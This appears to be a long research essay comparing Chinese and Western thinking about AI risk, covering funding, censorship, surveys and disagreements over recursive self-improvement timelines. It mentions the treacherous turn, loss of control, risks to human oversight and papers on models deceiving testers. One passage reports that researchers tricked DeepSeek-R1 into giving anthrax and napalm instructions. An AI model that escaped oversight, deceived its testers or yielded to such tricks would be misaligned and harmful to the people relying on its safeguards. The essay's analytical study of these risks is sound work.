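Some Chinese work on AI risk seems to have developed at least partly in parallel with Western arguments. The historian of science Liu Yidong (2020) warned of 致毁知识 ("ruin-causing knowledge"), a term with no English counterpart, in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (roughly, "Major Technological Risks and the Crisis of Human Safety"). The warning was part of a general theory of dangerous technologies that outrun humanity's defences, but Wang Yanyu (2020), a colleague at the same institute, applied the term to AI. Wang listed it as a keyword in *人工智能风险研究* (roughly, "Research on AI Risk") and named human-level AI as the major future risk. The examples in these works could still come from Western sources, which a scholar could check by tracing the references.

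Western arguments about AI risk can change when Chinese writers adopt them. Liu and colleagues tie the treacherous turn to an AI becoming conscious, which Bostrom does not. Yu Hai's objection to Harari also rested on consciousness, and according to Logogram, Zhang Bo links catastrophe to machines with "subjective consciousness". Readers who learn that the danger depends on consciousness may reasonably stop worrying once they decide that machines will never be conscious.

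Huang has moved closer to the Western debate without becoming an alarmist. He now distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, such as pollution from fertiliser, and counts the flood of poor AI-written text as a slow one. He has urged people to invest as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubts they will. He still hopes AI will be a "guardian" of human civilisation.

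### Who may still lack access

Lack of access to Western arguments has not been a plausible explanation for the views of China's leading AI scientists since at least 2018, when Zhou Zhihua and Huang were debating in print. It remained plausible for the rest of the field for a few more years. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Chinese universities and companies paid little attention to making artificial general intelligence safe, and Wang Yanyu had called AI risk a field that Chinese scholars urgently needed to start studying. These separate groups made the same complaint, which makes it more credible, although academics often say that others neglect their subject. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the Beijing forum in 2023, a Chinese AI researcher would have found the argument hard to miss.

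Officials who write AI policy knew the broad idea of keeping AI under human control by 2021, and their own framework included the loss-of-control scenario by 2024. The same may not be true of provincial officials. Technology readers could follow the debate closely from 2025. Before that they had the books and frequent headlines, so some of them probably knew of the fear without knowing the reasons for it.

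For the wider public, unequal access to the arguments is still a plausible explanation in late 2026. Chinese newspapers and Party websites now print the warnings, and sometimes the reasoning, but a retired teacher in Henan who reads neither Zhihu nor Qiushi could easily have seen only the headlines. Showing that access explains the difference between the two countries would require evidence that a similar teacher in the United States is more likely to have come across the argument.

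## Who writes about AI risk in China, and who in the West reads them?

Very few people in China can make a living explaining AI risk to the general public. Most of those who write about the subject are professors or scientists at state-backed laboratories. Few people in the West read them, because little of their work apart from technical papers appears in English.

### Why there are so few independent writers

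In October 2026 Nick Corvino, who had polled the students in Beijing with Li, argued in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, that AI safety in China lacks money more than concern. While living in Beijing, he met plenty of talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but the only openings were underfunded PhD places and a handful of jobs. Worrying about AI is "more of a hobby" in China, Corvino writes, while in San Francisco or London it can be a well-paid career.

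Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two enthusiasts among them could finance a whole field. Corvino thinks the law is a large part of the reason none has.

The Charity Law of 2016 gave Chinese charities a clear legal status but required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. In 2023 legislators added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Officials wanted private money for schools and hospitals but did not want charities to set their own political agenda. A donor can safely pay for a school, but probably can't safely pay ten people to write that AI, a national priority, might kill everyone.

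Under the Overseas NGO Law, which took effect in January 2017, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the money going through the partner's bank account. The public security authorities oversee the system. An American foundation therefore can't simply pay a writer in Chengdu to explain AI risk. Finding out what it may do is also difficult. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned clients in *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) that the rules were still changing. Corvino cites Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese nonprofits had received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80–90% from Chinese sources a few years after it.

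The total amount of giving also differs. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American one. This matters because an individual can back an unpopular idea on a whim, and a company that depends on official goodwill is unlikely to. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety, and expects more than $1 billion in 2027 as AI companies go public. By late November Anthropic had done so, as Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. (Chen also suspects that many of the donors are heavily invested in AI, so a crash could take much of the money away again.)

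Chinese donors give far less than American donors, $21 billion compared with $557 billion, but that is enough to fund AI safety research. Corvino's estimate of spending on AI safety is at most about 0.1% of American giving. The same share of Chinese giving would be roughly $9–23 million a year, enough to employ a hundred or more researchers even at $75,000 each, a high salary in China. Chinese donors also gave about $2 billion to scientific research in 2023, several times what Western donors spend on AI safety. It is unclear why none of the big Chinese donors funds this work.

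Nobody has measured how little money independent groups get. EconoTimes notes that the donation figures don't separate AI safety from other research. Corvino's "basically no money" is the impression of someone who knows people in the field.

### Where the jobs are

Companies do pay for work on AI *anquan*, but much of it has little to do with losing control of AI. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market for help with the government's registration of chatbots, which has now received more than 6,000 filings. An applicant needs a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The writer posed as a student start-up and found sellers on the shopping site Taobao who offered to help, at prices that seemed negotiable. These customers need their chatbots to avoid subjects such as Tiananmen Square, which gives them no reason to pay for writing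 about superintelligence.

Concordia AI, Brian Tse's consultancy, is the best-known organisation outside the state and the universities. It publishes an annual report on AI safety in China, a database of research papers and a website that compares the capability and safety of 47 leading models, in Chinese and English.

The largest institutions belong to the state or depend on it, and none of them works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest. It has a dedicated safety programme, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the group that drafts AI safety standards for the national committee TC260. But the laboratory also builds large language models, so safety has to compete for staff and money. Safety can lose that competition, as it has at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy's chair, Huang Tiejun, has called for investment in safety, but the academy has not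 been a major producer of safety research, as Logogram points out.

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of eight existing bodies, in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists the members, which include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing academy and two research institutes under the industry ministry. The association began without its own budget or staff.

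*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the institute, a network of institutions, had its phone number and address at Tsinghua. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of testing models itself, unlike the British and American institutes. Using a network spared the government from choosing one institution over the others. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They still count the launch as a victory for scientists who had warned of catastrophic risks for years, since it gave people such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan a formal platform.

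That platform was aimed at foreigners. When DigiChina checked the association's website soon after the launch, it was only in English. The association has since dealt with Chinese companies too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that developers renewed their safety pledges under the association's name in 2025, though DeepSeek was absent.

Professors write most of the rest. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and describes the trip in *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution episode that Anthropic sponsored. Labenz found no equivalent of the American nonprofits in which a few eccentrics persuade one rich patron to fund their work on an unpopular idea for a decade. He asked a professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch, and whether they read *AI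 2027*. The professor said no to both, asked whether Americans really did that, and called *AI 2027* "too political".

### Counting the papers

Concordia AI's July 2026 report counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

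The number of papers depends on which ones are counted. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI counted only papers and preprints that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied frontier models, meaning mainly large models or AI models for scientific research. By that definition, there were nearly 15 papers a month between April 2023 and May 2024. If the definition has stayed about the same, output has almost quadrupled since then. However, single months are not a reliable measure of a trend, because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines.

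Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. If that is right, China produces less AI safety research than the West, but not a tiny amount. Research is different from public argument, though, because a newspaper reader could read an excellent paper on how models deceive their testers without learning why anyone should worry.

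### A harsh verdict from 2023

In 2023 a Chinese writer posted a gloomy assessment of AI safety in China on an English-language forum for people who worry about AI. The writer found that Chinese forums on the subject consisted mostly of expatriates and people living outside China, who posted in English and repeated or translated Western concepts. According to the post, only one group in the country was doing technical work on alignment, and its founder was paying for everything personally. The writer concluded that more than five years of effort by enthusiasts had not produced an AI safety field in China.

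Several readers objected to the post. One complained that it offered almost no evidence. Another, who had left China in 2015, had recently given an interview about AI safety to the Chinese magazine Sanlian Life Week (三联生活周刊). The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and some of its readers got in touch to express interest. A third had co-written an article about extinction risk for a Chinese academic newspaper. The post's writer then conceded that the forums in question were mostly expatriate and invitation-only, and that finding native Chinese discussions would take more research.

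The original verdict therefore came partly from looking in the wrong place, but it was still useful evidence about money. The writer said colleagues rarely dismissed AI risk. They found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, and went back to their tasks. Corvino reached much the same conclusion three years later.

The claim that China has no AI safety field is now out of date. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres where safety researchers work side by side. The complaint that Chinese researchers repeat Western concepts has more support. Slides at the launch showed the logos of METR, Apollo Research and other Western groups as inspiration, and Labenz says many Chinese papers choose nearly the same subjects as Western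 work.

Labenz thinks at least one idea arose independently. A speaker in Shanghai presented a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model so that developers can switch those parts off. American researchers had developed a similar method. But Labenz also learned that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read the American safety debate every day and write a report for its staff. Such close attention to American work makes it hard to establish that an idea arose independently.

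### What English readers see

Labenz could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch. Chinese researchers often publish technical papers in English, so specialists can follow them, but speeches, newspaper interviews and policy arguments mostly don't appear in English. A reader who relies on English will find many Chinese experiments but very little Chinese debate, and may conclude, as Thomas Mahnken told Congress he suspected, that no debate exists.

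Few people could correct this impression. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, names Matt Sheehan, Jeffrey Ding, Concordia AI and the writers around ChinaTalk, and says that treaty proposals rarely draw on their work. The new China AI Bulletin's editors likewise say that people discussing international coordination often have an "incomplete or outdated picture" of China.

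With so few translators, their choice of texts matters a great deal. Jeffrey Ding lets readers of the newsletter ChinAI vote on what to translate. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding reports that they voted overwhelmingly for a long white paper on AI *anquan* from a government research institute. Subscribers who vote are likely to be interested in safety already, so their vote is not a measure of how much space the subject takes up in Chinese writing on AI.

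CSIS Interpret, a translation project at an American think tank, gave a very different impression in April 2024. It presented four Chinese texts about the risks of AI: a white paper on AI-generated content, a vice minister's remarks on linking brains with computers, a report of a government meeting, and an article on ChatGPT and national security by a journalism professor and a master's student. In their commentary in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers discuss economic growth, undesirable content and American dominance. Neither mentions extinction or AI that escapes human control. That same year, Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for Chinese statements about extreme risks and found many. Readers would have overestimated the difference between China and the West if they read only CSIS Interpret, or the agreement if they read only Wasil and Durgin.

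Profiles of scientists have the same weakness. Logogram chose Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, so the profiles are good evidence of what these three think but weak evidence of what their colleagues think. Logogram also suspects that some Chinese experts, especially those whose interest is recent and shallow, talk about AI safety largely to join a supposed global class of visionaries.

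Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. A campaigner for a treaty could quote the acknowledgement, while an opponent could quote the ranking from the same report.

A slogan is even easier to misread. When Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) in July 2026, the Wall Street Journal read this as support for open-source AI models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian think tank, traces the phrase to a 2017 policy document, where it seems to mean something broader, closer to sharing in general. The newspaper's reading was not absurd, since Alibaba announced two days later that its next model would be open-source. But with a translator's footnote, readers would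 have known that Xi was repeating an old phrase.

Western readers can also give Chinese official language too much credit. In 2025 an opinion article in Nature praised China's commitment to regulating AI and urged other governments to join the global AI organisation China had proposed. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* responded with tests of Chinese models. Its researchers used simple tricks to get DeepSeek-R1 to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and napalm, a weakness that translating more speeches would not have revealed.

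### Cause or result?

A shortage of commentators could be a result of low concern as well as a cause of it. If Chinese donors found the extinction argument unconvincing, they would not pay people to write about it, even if the law allowed it. Corvino's figures can't rule this out, because they show where the money goes but not why donors give it.

The West's history suggests that concern about AI risk and funding feed each other. Corvino recalls that as late as 2019 ideas about AI safety sounded like science fiction, and Labenz traces almost the entire Western field to a few odd people with a patron. A very small group was concerned first. Funding then paid for more people to explain the argument, and they persuaded others, including new donors. China had at least one possible patron, the founder who was the sole funder of a research group in 2023. In reply to the gloomy assessment, the founder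 said that a lack of money and researchers was slowing the work.

The growth in papers supports Corvino. Once universities and state laboratories offered jobs, researchers filled them, so there can't have been a severe shortage of willing people. It is less clear why the institutions offered those jobs. University leaders may have become worried about AI themselves, or noticed that safety had become a respectable subject abroad.

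The think-tank staff who ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority had salaries and had considered the risk, so lack of money does not explain why they weren't more worried. Limits on what critics may publish could have influenced their wording, but it is not clear that Chinese equivalents of the American nonprofits would have changed their ranking.

Philanthropy may also make the West look more worried than it is. If donors stopped giving their $250–600 million a year, fewer people would write about extinction in English, and the Chinese and Western public debates would look more alike without anybody changing their mind.

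## How much does control of speech hide?

Censorship and fear of punishment keep many complaints about AI, especially about surveillance, out of public view in China. There is much less evidence that they hide a widespread fear of losing control of AI, a risk the Party's own newspaper has discussed.

### Control or consent

In June 2026 the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argued that China's AI debate is quiet because the state controls it, and that outsiders should not mistake the quiet for public agreement. Censors had deleted articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway. When she later warned that a national online identity system would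 greatly extend state control over people's lives, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

Wang's larger point is that someone in China who complains online about an AI scam has no organisation to take up the complaint, because the government has crushed independent groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, environmental campaigners and parents turn complaints about AI into lawsuits and lobbying. Chinese business leaders have become cautious too. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators.

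These cases show that the state silences some critics, but none of the deleted articles Wang describes was about AI escaping human control. The writers who wanted foreign tools were, if anything, asking for more AI. Lao objected to what the state does with the technology, and criticizing the state's conduct would be dangerous even if no AI were involved.

Wang concedes that worries about jobs and scams can appear in public, and worries about jobs appear quite prominently. The official trade union newspaper, Workers' Daily, warned that AI threatened 70 million jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). According to Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, a DeepSeek spokesperson told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI would eventually replace most human jobs and "shake society to its core". In October 2026 the State Council asked local governments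 to be careful about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) considers this the first unequivocal call from such an authoritative body to slow adoption.

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* argues that censorship alone can't explain why Chinese society has responded to AI differently. It roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers must be physically present to do their jobs, compared with 47% of American workers, so a smaller share of them has reason to fear today's chatbots. Young people hoping for office careers are more anxious, and jokes about AI replacing workers have often gone viral.

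### What censors remove

The most detailed evidence of how Chinese censors choose their targets is from 2011. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, saved social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, then kept checking which ones disappeared. About 13% did. The researchers also found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. They compared the share of posts deleted during a burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. Deletion rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event, such as a protest, might lead people to act together. It fell by 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news.

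Censors tended to delete posts that might lead people to organise without the government. Harsh criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to be deleted. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a rumour that iodine in salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted much of the discussion, although it had nothing to do with politics. On a local website in Wenzhou, they removed every post supporting an environmental activist, probably because he had organised people before, even though the central government supported him.

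Censors also tried to remove all pornography and all criticism of censorship. (One of the heavily censored events was an attack with shoes and eggs on Fang Binxing, the firewall's architect.)

Other scholars think the censors mainly protect the Party's reputation. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the findings of King and colleagues with the view that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Neither theory was about AI, but one can extend both to it:

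| Topic | Censors who fear collective action would | Censors who protect the Party's legitimacy would |
|---|---|---|
| An essay on AI causing human extinction | Leave it | Leave it, unless it blames the Party |
| Forecasts of job losses | Leave them | Mostly leave them |
| A drivers' protest against robotaxis | Delete it | Delete it if officials look responsible |
| A mass petition to pause AI | Delete it | Probably delete it, since AI is a state project |
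| An article calling China an "AI island" | Leave it | Delete it |
| Criticism of censorship by AI | Delete it | Delete it |

Wang's cases fit the legitimacy theory better, because an article about an "AI island" isn't a call to protest. Lao's case could fit either theory. An online identity system would help the authorities trace people who write forbidden posts, so attacking it comes close to criticising the censors. But under both theories, an abstract essay on extinction should be fairly safe from censorship.

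Censorship has changed since 2011, when people did most of it by hand. The Carnegie Endowment describes how AI now helps censor private conversations. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi's reference to immortality, and the colleague never received it. If deletion takes almost no effort, censors can be less selective than they were in 2011.

An archive of deleted articles can prove that censors removed a particular article, but it can't show how often they remove articles on the same subject. China Digital Times, a site that documents Chinese censorship, added 31 articles to its archive in September 2026, the month of Amodei's essay, but it describes the archive as a small fraction of what disappears each day (*Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026*, 2026).

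### A warning in People's Daily

Zeng Yi's interview supports the prediction that abstract warnings are fairly safe to make. People's Daily published the Chinese original on 9 January 2026 under the headline 为何全球关注超级人工智能 (roughly, "Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), and China Daily printed English excerpts a month later. Besides arguing for a slower pace, Zeng asked what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent". Zeng said that even small differences between its goals and human values could be catastrophic, because its abilities would magnify them. Zeng also opposed weakening safety guardrails to preserve a model's capabilities.

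The word "extinction" does not appear in the English excerpts. The closest phrase is "an irreversible and perilous situation" for human society. However, the Qiushi article of November 2026 did mention a threat to human survival, so the subject is not forbidden.

Zeng also stayed well within what is safe to say. In the excerpts, Zeng doesn't criticise any Chinese company or ask readers to do anything, and praises China's own proposals for governing AI. A less prominent writer who accused a Chinese company of endangering humanity might not have the same freedom. The interview therefore shows that people can discuss the danger, but not that they can campaign against it.

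### Saying what is safe

People may also hide their views from pollsters by stating the opinion that seems safe instead of the one they hold. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for this.

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) measured how much people hide their opinions, using a sample of 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018, soon after China abolished presidential term limits. Participants answered some questions both directly and through list experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones.

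| Opinion | Asked directly | Asked indirectly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 points |
| Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Supports ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 points |

The difference was largest on the question closest to Xi's own power. But the indirect estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%, which includes the figure from direct questioning. Nicholson and Huang also cite earlier estimates of how much people overstate their trust or confidence in national leaders, which range from 4 points in face-to-face interviews to 28 points online.

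Some evidence suggests that fear is not widespread. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which people did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Party. They may have felt free to answer honestly, or they may have assumed that the Party could see their answers to any survey.

These studies concern politics, but they give a sense of how much preference falsification could affect surveys about AI. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI. Subtracting even the largest estimate, 28 points, would leave 41%, still above the American figure of 35%. The correction is probably much smaller, since an opinion about AI in everyday life is surely less sensitive than one about national leaders. Preference falsification could therefore exaggerate Chinese optimism, but it probably doesn't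 explain the whole gap.

Self-censorship could matter more for answers about extinction. Only 17% of the students in Beijing saw AI as a threat to the human race, compared with 44% of Americans in the differently worded YouGov poll. If the students had hidden their fears as much as internet users hid their doubts about the term limit, the true figure would be about 40%, and the gap would almost vanish. A correction as small as the one for local government would raise the students' figure only to 22%.

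The smaller correction seems more likely. People can hide an opinion only if they know which answer is safe, and in April 2024 the Party had no well-known position on whether AI might end humanity. The students' other answers also suggest that they spoke fairly freely. Among the risks of AI, they most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy as their first choice, and this was the subject on which the authorities silenced Lao.

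Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that AFP found a mixture of concern and pragmatism about AI among people it interviewed in Shanghai. A pharmaceutical worker who gave her name as Jenny said that no business would restrict itself, just as no driver would ask for every light to be red. She may well have meant it, but it was also safe to support regulation because the government does too.

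### What experts say in private

If Chinese experts were hiding a great deal of alarm, they should sound more worried in private than in public. Known accounts of their private conversations don't show this. In September 2026, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held unofficial talks with American counterparts. Participants said that both sides feared extremely powerful systems might escape control, according to a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic. Zeng and other Chinese scientists had already expressed the same fear in public.

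Informal conversations can still be more useful than speeches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that an American delegation met researchers, officials and industry representatives in Shanghai and Beijing, and found that some of the most substantive conversations took place in hallways, over meals and in private sessions. But people who accept invitations to discuss loss of control are likely to be unusually worried about it. The professor who told Nathan Labenz that colleagues did not compare estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe over lunch may be more typical.

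Chinese researchers may also adjust what they say in private meetings to suit their listeners. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a visit by foreign AI experts, whose hosts seemed eager to exchange technical knowledge. The Beijing News then quoted an anonymous source who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. A foreign visitor who hears a Chinese researcher worry about AI can't be sure whether the researcher usually holds that view or is expressing it to make a good impression.

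### Reasons to sound worried

Some people gain by exaggerating their concern. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts want global standing, and a prominent person may also repeat a message because they were told to. Money can matter too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for safeguarding AI systems.

Logogram argues that the Chinese statements are very unlikely to be meant mainly to fool foreigners, since most of those it cites are in Chinese and many were for domestic audiences only. Statements that foreigners never saw would be a remarkably incompetent way to deceive them, and would mainly affect Chinese public opinion.

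This answers the charge of deception well, but it answers the charge of seeking status less well, because a scientist can also win prestige, funding or a place on a government committee by sounding far-sighted in Chinese. But Huang Tiejun wrote about superintelligence in 2015 and Zhou Zhihua warned against building artificial general intelligence in 2018, years before the subject became fashionable, so neither is likely to have been following a trend.

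Western speakers have incentives too. Walsh (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, a column in the state-run China Daily Global, pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI has a lot to gain by talking up what the company's technology can do. Walsh also noted that leaders of other world-changing sciences don't issue existential warnings. A company that calls its product dangerous may impress investors, but it also invites regulation, so it has reasons both to stress the danger and to play it down. An American safety researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about AI has a reason to keep sounding worried, and most Chinese professors don't have that reason.

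### Which differences could censorship produce?

Censorship and the suppression of independent groups could explain why China has no large public campaign to pause AI. Such a campaign needs people to act together, which censors in 2011 tried hardest to prevent. Self-censorship probably also explains why Chinese versions of Western essays leave out passages about the Party.

Control of speech could also help explain the silence of Chinese executives. The essay *Mandate of AI* describes an unwritten social contract in which questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning belong to the state and the academics it funds, while companies build the technology. An engineer at a Chinese company who shared Jacob Coxon's fears would have good reason not to resign and publish them. The lack of such resignations is therefore very weak evidence of what Chinese engineers believe.

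It is less clear that censorship explains why warnings about extinction rarely go viral in China. In 2011 censors left alone most bursts of discussion about policy and ordinary news. If they still do, a Chinese essay on superintelligence that attracts few readers may not interest many people.

Control of speech can also change beliefs. If censors delete articles about facial recognition for years, fewer people will think of it as a danger, and even an anonymous survey will show less concern. This is a form of unequal exposure to ideas, and people's honest answers can't reveal it.

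Fear of the censors is a poor explanation for the priorities of those in power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had little reason to fear them when he wrote his essay on AI risks, which The Straits Times noted leaves out extinction. One would expect that omission from a security minister who worries more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. Censorship also doesn't easily explain Huang's forecast of human-level AI in about 2045, since there was no obvious political reason to prefer that date to 2030.

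## On which questions do Chinese and Western experts disagree?

Experts in China and the West name much the same risks, but many in China expect AI that improves itself to arrive later. Chinese officials also treat a threat to the Communist Party's rule as one of the worst things AI could cause. Evidence could settle the disagreement about timing, but not how much the Party's survival ought to matter. Experts also disagree about whether language models lead to human-level AI, whether AI is a tool or an agent, whether a strong state could switch off a rogue system, and whether companies should let anyone download their best models. Most of these questions also divide experts within China and within the West.

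### How soon could AI improve itself?

American AI companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement and think takeoff, the point after which progress might outrun human control, could be close. According to Kyle Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026), Chinese companies work on self-improvement too, but they lack computing power and progress more slowly, so they think takeoff is far off. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers share this view, so they have little reason to slow down and concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI.

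A chip shortage in Beijing is a good reason to expect a late takeoff there, but not in California. Even in Beijing, the delay may be short. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who puts American companies several months ahead. Unless that lead grows, it can't explain why one side expects takeoff soon and the other much later.

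Some Chinese company leaders also sounded less relaxed in the second half of 2026 than Chan's account suggests. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, founded Z.ai, also called Zhipu. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that he told a Beijing conference in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed, and that the returns from adding computing power were starting to diminish. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that in July he sent employees a letter announcing "Touch High", a plan for Z.ai to put the pursuit of artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit for two years.

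OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* (roughly, "What Was in the Zhipu CEO's Urgent Letter") describes the plan, which includes a model that writes its own code, makes its own training data and trains itself. Tang suspects that American companies are building clusters of a million or more chips for this purpose. In September Z.ai assigned about 60% of the proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising to its next models and a "fully self-training system", CNA reports.

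Four days later Tang posted a progress report saying that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work to move a newer model onto Chinese-made chips, and had more than tripled the system's throughput. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026; roughly, "Zhipu Founder Tang Jie: The Smallest Loop of Recursive Self-Improvement Has Appeared") reports that Tang still considered full self-improvement far off, but said a loop was already running in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model.

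Tang therefore agrees with Chan's companies that full self-improvement is distant, though he presumably expects it well before Huang Tiejun's 2045, since he is spending up to $3 billion partly on a self-training system. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to general intelligence and warning of new risks to human oversight. Chan had written in September that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. Tang's warning comes close to this, but it concerns oversight rather than extinction.

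Founders raising money have a reason to make their goals sound near, so engineers' views are useful too. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a blog post in which he expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. Better kernels make it cheaper to train the next model, so AI writing them is a small part of self-improvement.

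Other Chinese experts are much calmer. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, says people still think AI is at a very early stage. The remark appears in Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* (roughly, "China Isn't Afraid of an AI 'Doomsday'"), a Russian summary of a New York Times article. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a five-stage road map to self-improvement in September but gave no timetable.

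Westerners disagree among themselves at least as much. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London called the idea of AI making ever better AI by itself "nonsense". He argued that such a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Brookings, an American think tank, published an argument that progress had reached a plateau, but the results of 2026 have since disproved it.

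### Do language models lead to general intelligence?

Someone who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to fear that bigger ones will escape control. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) collects such doubts from leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's achievements with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua says the models use computing power inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says they don't know when or why they are wrong.

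Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on language models and general intelligence. They found 78, kept 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on the models' shortcomings. These papers are weaker evidence of doubt than the scientists' statements. The 24 include a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt and a paper on more efficient ways to adapt large models. Researchers who write such papers may well be trying to improve language models rather than replace them.

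Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has a more developed alternative, which he calls the third generation of AI. Logogram summarises his history of the field:

1. The first generation consisted of expert systems, which followed rules that people wrote down. They were rigid and could do little.
2. The second generation learns from data. It is more capable, but it isn't robust, controllable or explainable.
3. The third generation would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to overcome the faults of both.

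Zhang also thinks that a machine needs a body. In his view, language models first interact with people, then agents interact with a virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. He has also said that people who want machines to become intelligent cannot make them completely obedient and must give them some freedom and initiative. If he is right, today's language models won't lead to a takeover, but the machines that replace them might be harder to control.

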